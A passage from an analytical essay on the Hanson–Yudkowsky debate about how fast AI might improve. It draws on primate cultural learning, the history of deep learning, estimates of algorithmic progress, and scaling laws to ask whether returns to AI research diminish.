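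Reindl and colleagues also point out that researchers use "cumulative culture" in two senses. Some mean any process in which a tradition improves as it passes from one individual to another. Others also require that the result be something no individual could have invented alone. Several animals may meet the first definition, but most of the evidence before 2024 suggested that only humans met the second.

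Two experiments have since weakened that contrast. Van Leeuwen and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (2024), gave 66 chimpanzees everything they needed to work a puzzle box, and in three months none succeeded. The researchers then taught one animal in each of the two groups, and 14 others picked up the skill. Bridges and colleagues, in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (2024), found that about a third of bees learned to open a two-step box from trained demonstrators, while bees without a demonstrator failed. Both species learned from others something they hadn't discovered alone, but people had to supply the original invention, and neither experiment showed animals building one improvement on another. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, Victoria Horner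 judged from earlier evidence that if other species have cumulative culture, it is extremely rare, and that still looks about right.

Humans therefore seem able to absorb more culture than chimpanzees can, as well as having inherited more of it. The apes that Herrmann's team tested had grown up in close contact with people and seen human skills, but had picked up very few of them. Hanson had suggested that chimpanzees can't hold even simple jobs because most animals, however clever, refuse to take orders. Domestication does matter, since dogs do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones. But reluctance to obey doesn't explain why an animal would fail to copy a trick that gets it a grape.

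### What was evolution selecting for?

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that the essay revisited some of Hanson's old arguments and added new ones, and that Christiano became the main defender of gradual takeoff. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano argued that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so it would not be surprising if some simple change made them much better at these things.

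AI developers do keep whatever makes a system more useful, so they should pick up the easy improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise without a comparable jump. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, offered an analogy in the comments on Ngo's essay. A physics student who turns to abstract algebra may learn it very fast because years of physics have prepared him. Anyone who tracked only his algebra would see a sudden leap, even though he had been learning steadily with a different aim.

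Christiano also answered the objection that evolution always selects for fitness and that culture is very good for fitness. He argued that natural selection can't look ahead to what will help distant descendants, and that the benefits of shared knowledge go largely to the group, while a parent who passes on a skill gains little from it personally.

Ngo was only half persuaded, giving about even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Cooperation is an obstacle, since speech is useless without a listener and a speaker may lie, but animals have evolved other kinds of altruism despite similar problems, often by starting among relatives. He thought it almost as likely that a little culture isn't worth much until a species is good at other things. In that case, even a designer who aimed at culture from the beginning would see its value rise suddenly.

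He was more doubtful about the developers, and gave only a 30% chance that they would continually pursue every simple but powerful change. They might spend years looking in the wrong place. Meanwhile computing power would accumulate, and the missing idea would have a large effect as soon as somebody found it. This seems the best reply to Christiano, because it requires only that developers overlook something important for long enough, not that they be as blind as natural selection.

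Changes in selection pressure also undermine the first step of Yudkowsky's argument, which assumed that the pressure was roughly constant. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes drawbacks of larger brains, such as harmful changes to the female pelvis and births that were early by primate standards, and reports that theorists now look for a runaway process that could have driven growth despite them. Perhaps cleverer rivals made cleverness more valuable, or a richer culture rewarded those who could learn more of it. In either case, the pressure for better brains would have risen as brains improved. If each gain took twice as much selection as the last, but selection also became twice as strong each time, progress would look steady even though returns were falling. Yudkowsky mentioned in the same post that selection on hominid brains may have sped up, yet he still concluded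 that returns had not diminished under constant pressure.

A runaway process would also make the effects of brains and culture harder to separate. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016), in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, compared zoo animals from two closely related species. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild, solved problems better than the more solitary Bornean ones. A comparison of two species can't establish the cause, but the result fits the idea that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve greater individual intelligence.

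### From apes to AI

The human case supports the claim that small changes in a mind's design can matter enormously, given enough time. Birds are further evidence that ability doesn't depend on brain size alone. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens performed much like great apes in tests modeled on Herrmann's, with brains less than a twentieth the size of a chimpanzee's. But nobody knows how small the human changes were. Brain volume only tripled, but six million years also allowed time for a great many changes to the wiring.

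It is much harder to show from this case that returns to better design don't diminish. Yudkowsky compared a threefold difference in brains with a thousandfold difference in what those brains can build. But people with essentially the same brain have made both stone spears and computer chips. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2013, when he wrote that all known technological progress had come from nearly constant brain architectures. Most of the thousandfold difference therefore comes from accumulated knowledge. Nobody has a measure of intelligence that would separate the contributions of better brains and knowledge over evolutionary time, so the rate of return is a guess. The fossil record also can't show what happens above the human level.

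The comparison is even further from settling whether one AI would outpace the others. Yudkowsky addressed this question in "Surprised by Brains" (2008), an imaginary argument between two observers at the dawn of humanity. The skeptic reasons that chimpanzees share 95% of their genes with humans, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas, and that even if they are worse at everything, humans will still gain by trading with them. He turned out to be wrong. Hanson replied in the comments that species boundaries block the transfer of useful genes. Early humans could not pass their better brains to chimpanzees, so the improvement could spread only as humans did, but within our own species people could copy each other.

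Yudkowsky answered that a human can't install an improved piece of cortex, even if AIs trade such improvements with each other. But a rival AI might well be able to run the improved code. Hanson asked why an innovation found by one AI would not soon spread to the others, and the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't answer that. Chimpanzees are a good model for rival developers only if a leader can keep its methods from its rivals as reliably as the species barrier kept human genes from chimpanzees.

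### Starting with the culture already built

The first humans had no written knowledge to learn from. They had to invent nearly everything that made their brains valuable, and they lost much of it whenever a group died out. A language model begins by training on an enormous body of human writing. Both sides of the debate can use this difference in their arguments.

Quintin Pope argues that the human leap gives no reason to expect a similar one in AI. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) responds to Nate Soares of MIRI, who used "sharp left turn" to mean a sudden jump in an AI's abilities that its training to behave well fails to keep up with. Before culture, Pope observes, each generation of animals went through billions of steps of learning, but what they learned died with them, and only a slight change in the mix of genes carried over. Once humans could build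 on what their parents knew, progress was bound to accelerate sharply, even if no individual had become much better at learning. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* stresses that developers don't train AI in this wasteful way. On this view, humans leapt ahead because they began to pass on what they learned, an advantage AI has had from the start.

This fits Hanson's picture well. If most of a mind's power comes from the many things it knows, an AI becomes capable by learning what people have already worked out. Much of that material is public, so several developers can train on it, and doing so gives none of them an exclusive advantage.

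Someone on Yudkowsky's side could use the same fact to argue for a fast takeoff. Early humans had better brains long before they achieved much with them, because knowledge accumulated so slowly. An AI with a better way of learning could immediately apply it to everything humans have written, and results might come within weeks. AI systems can also copy what they know almost perfectly, whereas a human skill that learners copied with 90% accuracy would reach only ten people on average.

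Training on human text also doesn't fully reproduce what culture did for humans. It gives an AI what people have already discovered, but culture let people keep adding to that knowledge. Much of what an AI system works out during a task is lost when the task ends, unless someone saves it or uses it in later training. A system that reliably kept these lessons and passed them to every copy of itself would accumulate knowledge as people do across lifetimes, but much faster than people ever could. Pope's argument makes a repeat of the first human leap less likely, but it doesn't rule out a leap of this second kind.

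## Does AI advance by a few deep insights or by accumulation?

In AI research, the choice between better brains and more knowledge becomes a choice between architecture (a mind's basic design) and content (what it knows and can do). Hanson suspected that the whole debate came down to this choice. In "Wrapping Up", his post of 7 December 2008, he imagined a large community of developers whose AIs improved mostly by gathering content, which they largely shared. That industry might grow very quickly, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the others. Such a lead would be easier to imagine if architecture were powerful and one team could find insights into it in quick succession.

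A simple model shows why the number of discoveries matters. Suppose each team has to make *n* discoveries one after another, and each takes a random time that averages *t*. Teams then take *nt* on average to finish, and typically differ from that average by about *t√n*. If the average is ten years, the typical deviation is five years with four discoveries and six months with 400, even when no team learns anything from another.

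Hanson also did a calculation on Yudkowsky's behalf. If twenty deep insights each doubled a system's effectiveness, just enough for it to find the next, they would multiply its power by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought this "nowhere near enough". Twenty doublings are far fewer than the sixty or so in his own estimate of a foom, but they would cover even the top of Yudkowsky's range for getting from an AI's critical point to nanotechnology. Hanson's request for evidence that powerful insights come so close together was harder to answer. In AI research, he saw "innumerable permutations on a few recycled architectural concepts".

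### Cyc, cities and cars

Hanson's main example of content was Cyc. Its founder, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, had earlier written Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so in 1984 he started Cyc, where his staff entered common-sense facts by hand as logical statements. They hoped Cyc would eventually know enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called Lenat's view reasonable and said any admirer of Eurisko should take it seriously. He also predicted that if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge, since no other source came close to its size.

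Yudkowsky replied that almost all of that knowledge was fake. His test was to replace every English name in a system with a random string of letters and see what the system could still do. He said Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but most of the rest was tokens with suggestive names. Hanson objected that this was a terrible test of knowledge, because the same swap would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. He added that nobody knew whether answering encyclopedia questions would turn out to be the best weak ability to start from.

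In 2010 Hanson compared minds with cities. By the figures he cited, the land in and around New York was worth more than a quarter of all land in developed countries in 2002, mainly because people want to be near the other people there. Yet nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a far better one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work because people have got many details right, and those details depend on each other so closely that a complete redesign would probably fail. Hanson thought the same was true of minds. When he brought up New York again at Jane Street, Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a certain design that does a certain job.

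Yudkowsky saw intelligence as the ability to learn many things, as distinct from knowing them. His model of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a diagram of which things influence which, with probabilities attached, that lets a program reason from effects back to causes. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and less computation than a human. He also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests some common mechanism matters a lot. Hanson thought a general difference in brain chemistry could explain this without clever people having a special brain architecture.

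Yudkowsky dismissed neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strength of the connections between many simple units. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" he listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence. One was to type in a huge number of common-sense facts, as Lenat was doing. Another was to raise enough venture capital for a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the most advanced neural networks on it. He compared such plans to hitting the problem with "a really big rock". He allowed that copying the brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, but did not say the same of the supercomputer.

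Hanson's view in 2011 was nearly the opposite. He wrote that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power. He thought the most recent ones also came from combining many small contributions, as in Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He gave new architecture only a little credit.

### What deep learning settled

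The next big success fitted Hanson's remark closely. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network that recognized objects in photographs, won the field's main contest by a wide margin. Its designers mostly used decades-old methods and trained the network on more than a million labeled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games. Language models followed the same pattern. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a network design that relates all the words in a passage to one another at once, and OpenAI then trained larger and larger versions. GPT-3 (2020) had almost the same design as GPT-2 (2019), but more than a hundred times as many adjustable numbers.

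Yudkowsky plainly underestimated how much computing power AI would need. As late as 2011, he expected the first intelligence that really worked to run on a two-gigahertz processor. Training a leading model now takes data centers that few companies can pay for. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown about 4.1 times a year. Ten years at that rate gives a factor of more than a million, about the same as Hanson's twenty insights, although what the models can do doesn't necessarily grow by the same factor.

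Hanson was just as wrong about how content would get into machines. In 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to create human-level intelligence by "just feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture". That roughly describes what developers went on to do. No leading language model was built on Cyc, but knowing a lot did turn out to matter enormously. In a comment on the same post, Hanson told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Language models do this by training on text from the web, without anyone typing the facts in.

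Yudkowsky's objections to Cyc have held up much better than his objections to neural networks. A language model starts with arbitrary code numbers for pieces of words. If its developers shuffled the numbers before training, it would learn just as well, because it learns the connections from how the pieces occur together. But it is a neural network, not a Bayes net, and it needs far more text than any person reads. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made much progress on this, and thinks they have mostly widened and improved the data. Part of Yudkowsky's complaint about neural networks still holds. He warned that people who don't know how their AI works can't predict that it will behave well, and researchers still can't read most of what goes on inside these networks.

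The city comparison fits a trained network, which is made up of billions of interdependent numbers that nobody could have chosen by hand. The program that trains the network, however, can be quite short. Hanson was right that complex minds improve through many small adjustments, but he didn't expect a simple procedure to make nearly all of them automatically.

### AlphaGo Zero and lumpy progress

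In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players after learning partly from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and one network instead of two, and it reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took this as evidence for his side, because centuries of human Go knowledge had proved unnecessary and one laboratory had managed without an economy of specialized suppliers. In about two years, computers had also gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, without improving themselves. He admitted that the speed had surprised him too, and that he had lost money betting against it.

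Hanson replied that programmers had long had simple, general tools, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting lines to data, that beat people at particular jobs. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more of these. He argued that software with broad abilities had always needed complicated combinations of tools, and he doubted that finding the last missing tool would let one team outdo the rest of the world.

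He had already made a related argument after AlphaGo's victory. His post *How Different AGI Software* (2016) compares a Go program to one firm's product, and human-level AI to a whole nation's economy. One innovation can transform a product, but nations grow steadily because they combine the work of many firms. He asked anyone who thought AI was different to show it with a dataset of software projects.

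Go also turned out to be a poor guide to what came next. It has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate its own practice. Developers instead trained language models on as much human writing as they could get. More recently they have combined the two approaches, first training a model on text and then letting it practice on problems with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the resulting "reasoning models" were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks.

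By 2018 Hanson was calling the issue "lumpiness", meaning the extent to which progress comes in a few large packages rather than many small ones. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he argued that one big gain shouldn't much change anyone's view of AI research, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change estimates of how large earthquakes usually are. Two big lumps in a row would be stronger evidence. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that GPT-2 and GPT-3 were another case of a simple, off-the-shelf design with a great deal of computing power beating more specialized programs. The two models show how far a simple design can go, but they are weaker evidence of lumpy insight, because both used an idea that Google had already published and much of the gain came from size.

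Hanson also proposed a test using citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution looks nearly the same in most fields. If AI research were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations, and he expected that they didn't. But he soon noticed that citations might depend on how an advance ranks within its field and not on how big it is, in which case every field would produce the same curve. A reader also objected that many small ideas can still cause a large jump if they only work in combination. The reader's example was the atomic bomb. None of the improvements that led to it produced any explosion on its own, but together they took the yield from zero to 22 kilotons.

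Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguished lumpy innovation from lumpy tasks. Tasks are lumpy when one system can do many of them much more efficiently than separate specialized services can. Hanson expected AI systems with a broader scope to need much more internal structure. He quoted several critics, including Rohin Shah, who thought deep learning had shown that a system trained as a whole works better than one assembled from parts. Shah has been closer to right so far, since a single language model can translate, write programs and explain a medical report. But this doesn't show that the ideas behind the model came in a few lumps. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still described very lumpy advances as rare.

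### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers now estimate how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same performance, and call the saving "algorithmic progress". This is close to what Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about. In 2013 Katja Grace surveyed several decades of work on chess, Go, physics simulation and other problems. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she concluded that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Most of the improvements were incremental, as Hanson would have expected.

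Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computing power language models needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. It fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, or roughly 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. The computing power that developers used grew by even more, a factor of about ten million in a decade.

Most newer estimates are higher, but they vary enormously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on a single scale, found somewhat faster progress than earlier work. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated that the computing power later developers need to match an existing model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated that the cost of running models, rather than training them, improves about threefold a year. *The nature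 of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cautions that similar numbers don't necessarily confirm one another.

The best summary is Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), by Anson Ho. His best guess is that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide because few developers publish how much computing power they use, and estimates based on only a few models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's similarly capable Grok 4 and used around a fifth of the training computation. Projecting that difference over a year gives a 244-million-fold (5¹²) improvement.

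Ho also points out that his own best guess, tenfold progress a year, implies about a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years apart. He finds this odd because the two designs don't look nearly different enough to account for it.

### Where the gains came from

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the improvements behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, changed one component at a time, and measured how much computing power each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the modern components cut that computing power by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate reductions gives a total gain of 21.7 times over the networks that came before the transformer, but the improvements overlapped, and the measured gain from combining them was only 7.9 times.

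They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times for an easy target and 29 times for a harder one, and they estimated 77 times at the computing budgets of 2017. Extending the trend to the budgets of 2023 gave the following breakdown:

| Change | Saving in computing power | Share of total |
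|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 times | 12% |
| **Together** | **about 3,360 times** | **100%** |

The savings multiply, so the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. A factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained, and some of it may come from better data, which the experiments did not test.

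These figures support Yudkowsky's belief that one change in architecture can matter more than dozens of small ones. But the transformer became so valuable only because developers kept buying more computing power, and smaller developers gained much less from it. The transformer can also make progress look steadier than it is. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger transformers, all with the same additional refinement, would seem to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but would always be twice as efficient as ordinary transformers.

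The 352-fold estimate is shaky, however. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the results depend on extrapolating trends across about five orders of magnitude of computing power. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) starts later, with GPT-2, so it excludes the switch to transformers. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of published model designs and public text collections from several years between 2019 and 2025. Newer designs cut the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7, and newer data cut it by a factor of 12. Much of the gain from data was due to better filtering of web pages, for example with a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Patel and Han warn that filtering may matter less for large models. They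 also think that work on model design contributed mainly by making enormous training runs possible, which small experiments can't measure.

The two studies are fairly consistent. One deep change came in 2017, and much of what followed was accumulation, a large part of it in what Hanson called content. Beren Millidge argued for the importance of data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), observing that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labeled data, each took in around a billion dollars a year, mostly from big AI laboratories as far as he could tell. Four decades after Lenat began, companies are again paying people to write down what they know, now as examples for a network to learn from.

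It is less clear what would happen if developers could no longer buy more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the worst case with the formula *C = min(A, T) · T*, where *C* is capability, *A* the quality of the algorithms and *T* the computing power used in training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add nothing until computing power catches up. But the paper also suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their budgets were growing. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for other kinds of improvement and find them.

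Insights like the transformer are also hard to recognize early. Their advantage is modest in small experiments, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some designs might do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A small team in a basement could have such an idea and drop it because it couldn't afford a test large enough to show the advantage.

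## Does AI progress show diminishing returns?

Hanson expected diminishing returns in AI, and late in his exchange with Yudkowsky he wrote of "low-hanging-fruit-first slowdowns". He added that dozens of factors in a growing economy speed each other up, yet the economy usually grows only exponentially. A self-improvement loop could produce a foom only if it were much stronger than everything that dampens it.

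Yudkowsky saw no reason for returns to fall just at the human level. He compared a law of diminishing returns with exactly the right strength to produce a gentle takeoff to a fairy tale. He conceded that some programs make poor use of extra hardware. He guessed that an AI halfway between a brute-force chess program and a human expert might find better designs only ten times as fast with ten thousand times the computing power, which is a power law with an exponent of one quarter.

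Hanson and Yudkowsky had no measurements of AI to draw on in 2008. Researchers now have many, but these measurements are of something different from what the two men were arguing about.

### How error falls with computing power

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. Its "loss" is a measure of its prediction error, and is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, on up to 23 billion tokens. As long as they divided computing power well between the size of the model and the length of its training, the loss closely followed a simple formula, now known as a scaling law:

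*L = (C₀/C)^0.05*

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the computing power used in training, and *C₀* is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by about 11%. Another 11% reduction takes another tenfold increase. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million, times the computing power. By this measure, returns diminish severely. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the trend was ending, but noted that it had to flatten out before the loss reached zero.

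It has to flatten because even a perfect predictor can't know which word a writer will choose next. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included this limit in a later formula:

*L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ*

*E* is the loss that would remain even with perfect prediction. The second term shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows, and the third shrinks as the number of training tokens *D* grows. After more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. They recommended increasing both in about equal proportion, which works out to roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

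To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as Gopher, an earlier model from the same company. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and trained on about four times as much text. It scored 67.6% on a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year later. Developers had been getting poor returns partly because they used added computing power to train larger models rather than to train on more text.

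Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from the colors in a published chart and found that the original formula did not fit them. Hoffmann's team had rounded its figures too much, and its fitting software had stopped too early. The correction raised the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82 but did not change the practical advice, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later confirmed.

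Returns diminish whether one measures loss from zero or from the floor, the best possible result, but they look much worse measured from zero. With the corrected figures, the formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, only 0.16 above the floor. Ten times the computing power, split evenly between size and text, would reduce the loss to 1.92, which is a cut of less than 3% in the total but about a third of the gap above the floor. Halving that gap would take about 50 times the computing power, whereas halving the whole loss took a million times in Kaplan's formula.

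Scaling laws are also an unreliable guide to much larger models. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published sets of training runs and looked for curves that fit them at least as well as the curve chosen by the standard method. When they extended these curves to 300 times the largest computing budget in each set, the estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Imperfect fitting caused some of this spread, but in an artificial example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still gave estimates that differed by a factor of 75. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a description of the range that researchers have tested. Such a law can't show whether returns will collapse or hold up far beyond that range.

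### What a small fall in loss can buy

Loss is a poor measure of usefulness. When it falls from 1.97 to 1.92, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises only from 13.9% to 14.6%. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, these gains multiply to make the whole passage about 10²³ times as probable. Many of the gains are trivial, such as a better guess at where a comma goes. But a few tokens, such as the answer at the end of a calculation, are hard to predict unless the model can work them out.

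Small gains in accuracy also multiply over long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and can't recover from a mistake, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ*, and succeeds half the time when *n* = ln 0.5/ln *p*. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. The same improvement would raise the score on a test of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points, but it would raise the chance of finishing a 500-step job from under 1% to about 61%.

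*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes experiments on this effect. The researchers gave models the plan and all the knowledge a task required, so they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models got through many more steps, even when smaller ones were nearly perfect at a single step. The results did not fit the formula exactly, because models made more mistakes once their context contained their own earlier mistakes, and making them larger did not fix this.

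The arithmetic helps explain how shrinking gains in accuracy can produce growing gains in what people can use a model for. But each tenfold increase in task length still requires eliminating nine in ten of the remaining errors.

### Practice and longer reasoning

The scaling laws above cover only training on text. Developers have since found two other ways to improve AI with more computing power. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. This method produced reasoning models. The other is to let a trained model reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts at the same problem.

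Both brought large gains at first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning had raised one model's score on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 71%. When the model attempted each problem 64 times and gave its most common answer, the score rose to 86.7%.

The value of repeated attempts depends on how likely the model is to succeed on each one and whether a person or program can recognize a correct answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it within 100 attempts and a 99% chance within about 460. If its chance per attempt is one in a million, 100 attempts raise it to only about one in 10,000.

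Returns to reinforcement learning also diminish. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Scores followed an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then leveling off below a ceiling. Some flattening is inevitable because no model can score above 100%, but a better training method could raise the ceiling, much as Chinchilla had improved on Gopher.

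The philosopher Toby Ord was more pessimistic. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he used charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model, to compare two ways of improving performance. He estimated that matching the improvement from 100 times as much computation at run time would take about 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning. This is a rough reading of two charts for one model, and later methods may do better.

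Reasoning models nevertheless improved very quickly, in part because developers had used so little computing power for reinforcement learning before. OpenAI used about ten times as much computing power to train o3 as it had for o1, which came out months earlier. Epoch AI pointed out in *How Far Can Reasoning Models Scale?* (2025) that such rapid growth couldn't last, because once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of a developer's chips, it can grow only as fast as the total supply.

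Longer reasoning also costs the developer money every time someone uses the model. This is one reason to train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's formula recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such a model costs more to train for the loss it reaches, but less to run. Developers want the most useful model for their money, which is often not the one with the lowest loss for a given training budget.

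### Beyond the best mathematicians

If returns fell sharply near human ability, AI should have struggled to surpass the best human experts. Mathematics is a good test. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Talented teenagers could solve these problems in a few hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which had been open since Christopher Sogge posed it in 1991.

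The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus. A wave can form a very sharp peak at a single moment before spreading out again, and Sogge proposed a precise limit on how much of that sharpness remains when one averages over a short period. The proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, two other central problems, in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room one needs to turn a needle, and human mathematicians had settled it in three dimensions only in 2025. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) presents the proof, which the models found on 18 October. By the next day there was also a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

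This is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's claim about the human level, at least in mathematics. Experts had tried for 35 years to find the answer, and no existing text contained it, so a system that could only absorb what people already knew would not have found it. The result is also stronger evidence than the earlier victories at Go, because mathematics is much more open-ended than a board game.

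The proof doesn't show how fast returns were falling before it. To work that out, we would need to know how much computing power OpenAI had used, including on failed attempts, and how much an easier problem would have needed. Progress can continue past the human level even if each step takes more resources than the last.

Mathematics also suits AI unusually well. A proof checker can reject a bad proof in moments, so a model can practice and try again as often as its developer's computing budget allows. In medicine, testing a treatment may take years and thousands of patients. A smarter system might choose better experiments, but it would still have to wait for most results. Returns could therefore stay high in mathematics long after they had fallen in fields where feedback is slow.

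### Faster spending, steady progress

Diminishing returns don't imply slower progress if inputs grow fast enough. Suppose the gap above the floor is proportional to *C^(−b)*, where *C* is computing power. If *C* grows by a factor *g* each year, the gap is multiplied by *g^(−b)* each year. With the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, *b* is about 0.18, so the gap shrinks by about 22% a year if computing power grows fourfold each year. Each improvement costs more than the last, but the yearly percentage reduction stays the same because spending keeps up.

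Spending has kept up so far. The roughly fourfold yearly growth in training computing power came partly from better chips and partly from larger budgets. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027.

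Research teams have grown too. The GPT-2 paper had six authors in 2019, the GPT-3 paper had 31 in 2020, and the GPT-4 technical report credited more than 250 people in 2023. Author lists are a crude measure because companies differ in whom they credit, but the increase is too large for that alone to explain.

Economists have found the same pattern in older technologies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it, which they estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. The density of transistors on chips had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, or grown about 35% a year. But by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so research productivity had fallen by nearly 7% a year. For the US economy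 as a whole, they found that research productivity halved about every 13 years.

The steady pace of Moore's Law depended on a steady increase in research effort. By a rough calculation, if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, growth in chip density would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9% by 2014. Density would have increased by a factor of about a thousand over the period, instead of about three million. The calculation assumes that progress got harder because chips were already so dense, and not simply because time had passed.

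Chips are therefore good evidence for Hanson's view that easy gains come first. But a slowdown does not necessarily follow, since chip progress remained fast for more than four decades. AI has followed the same pattern, with much faster growth in inputs. Its yearly progress has not visibly slowed, and the length of tasks that AI systems can complete has grown exponentially.

### When inputs grow more slowly

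Growth this fast can't continue for long, even if AI turns out to be extremely profitable. If the largest training run cost a billion dollars in 2027 and the cost kept multiplying by 2.4 each year, then a little over 13 years later a single run would cost more than the world's current yearly output, so growth has to slow well before then.

The table uses the same formula to show how a slowdown in computing power would affect progress if methods stayed the same.

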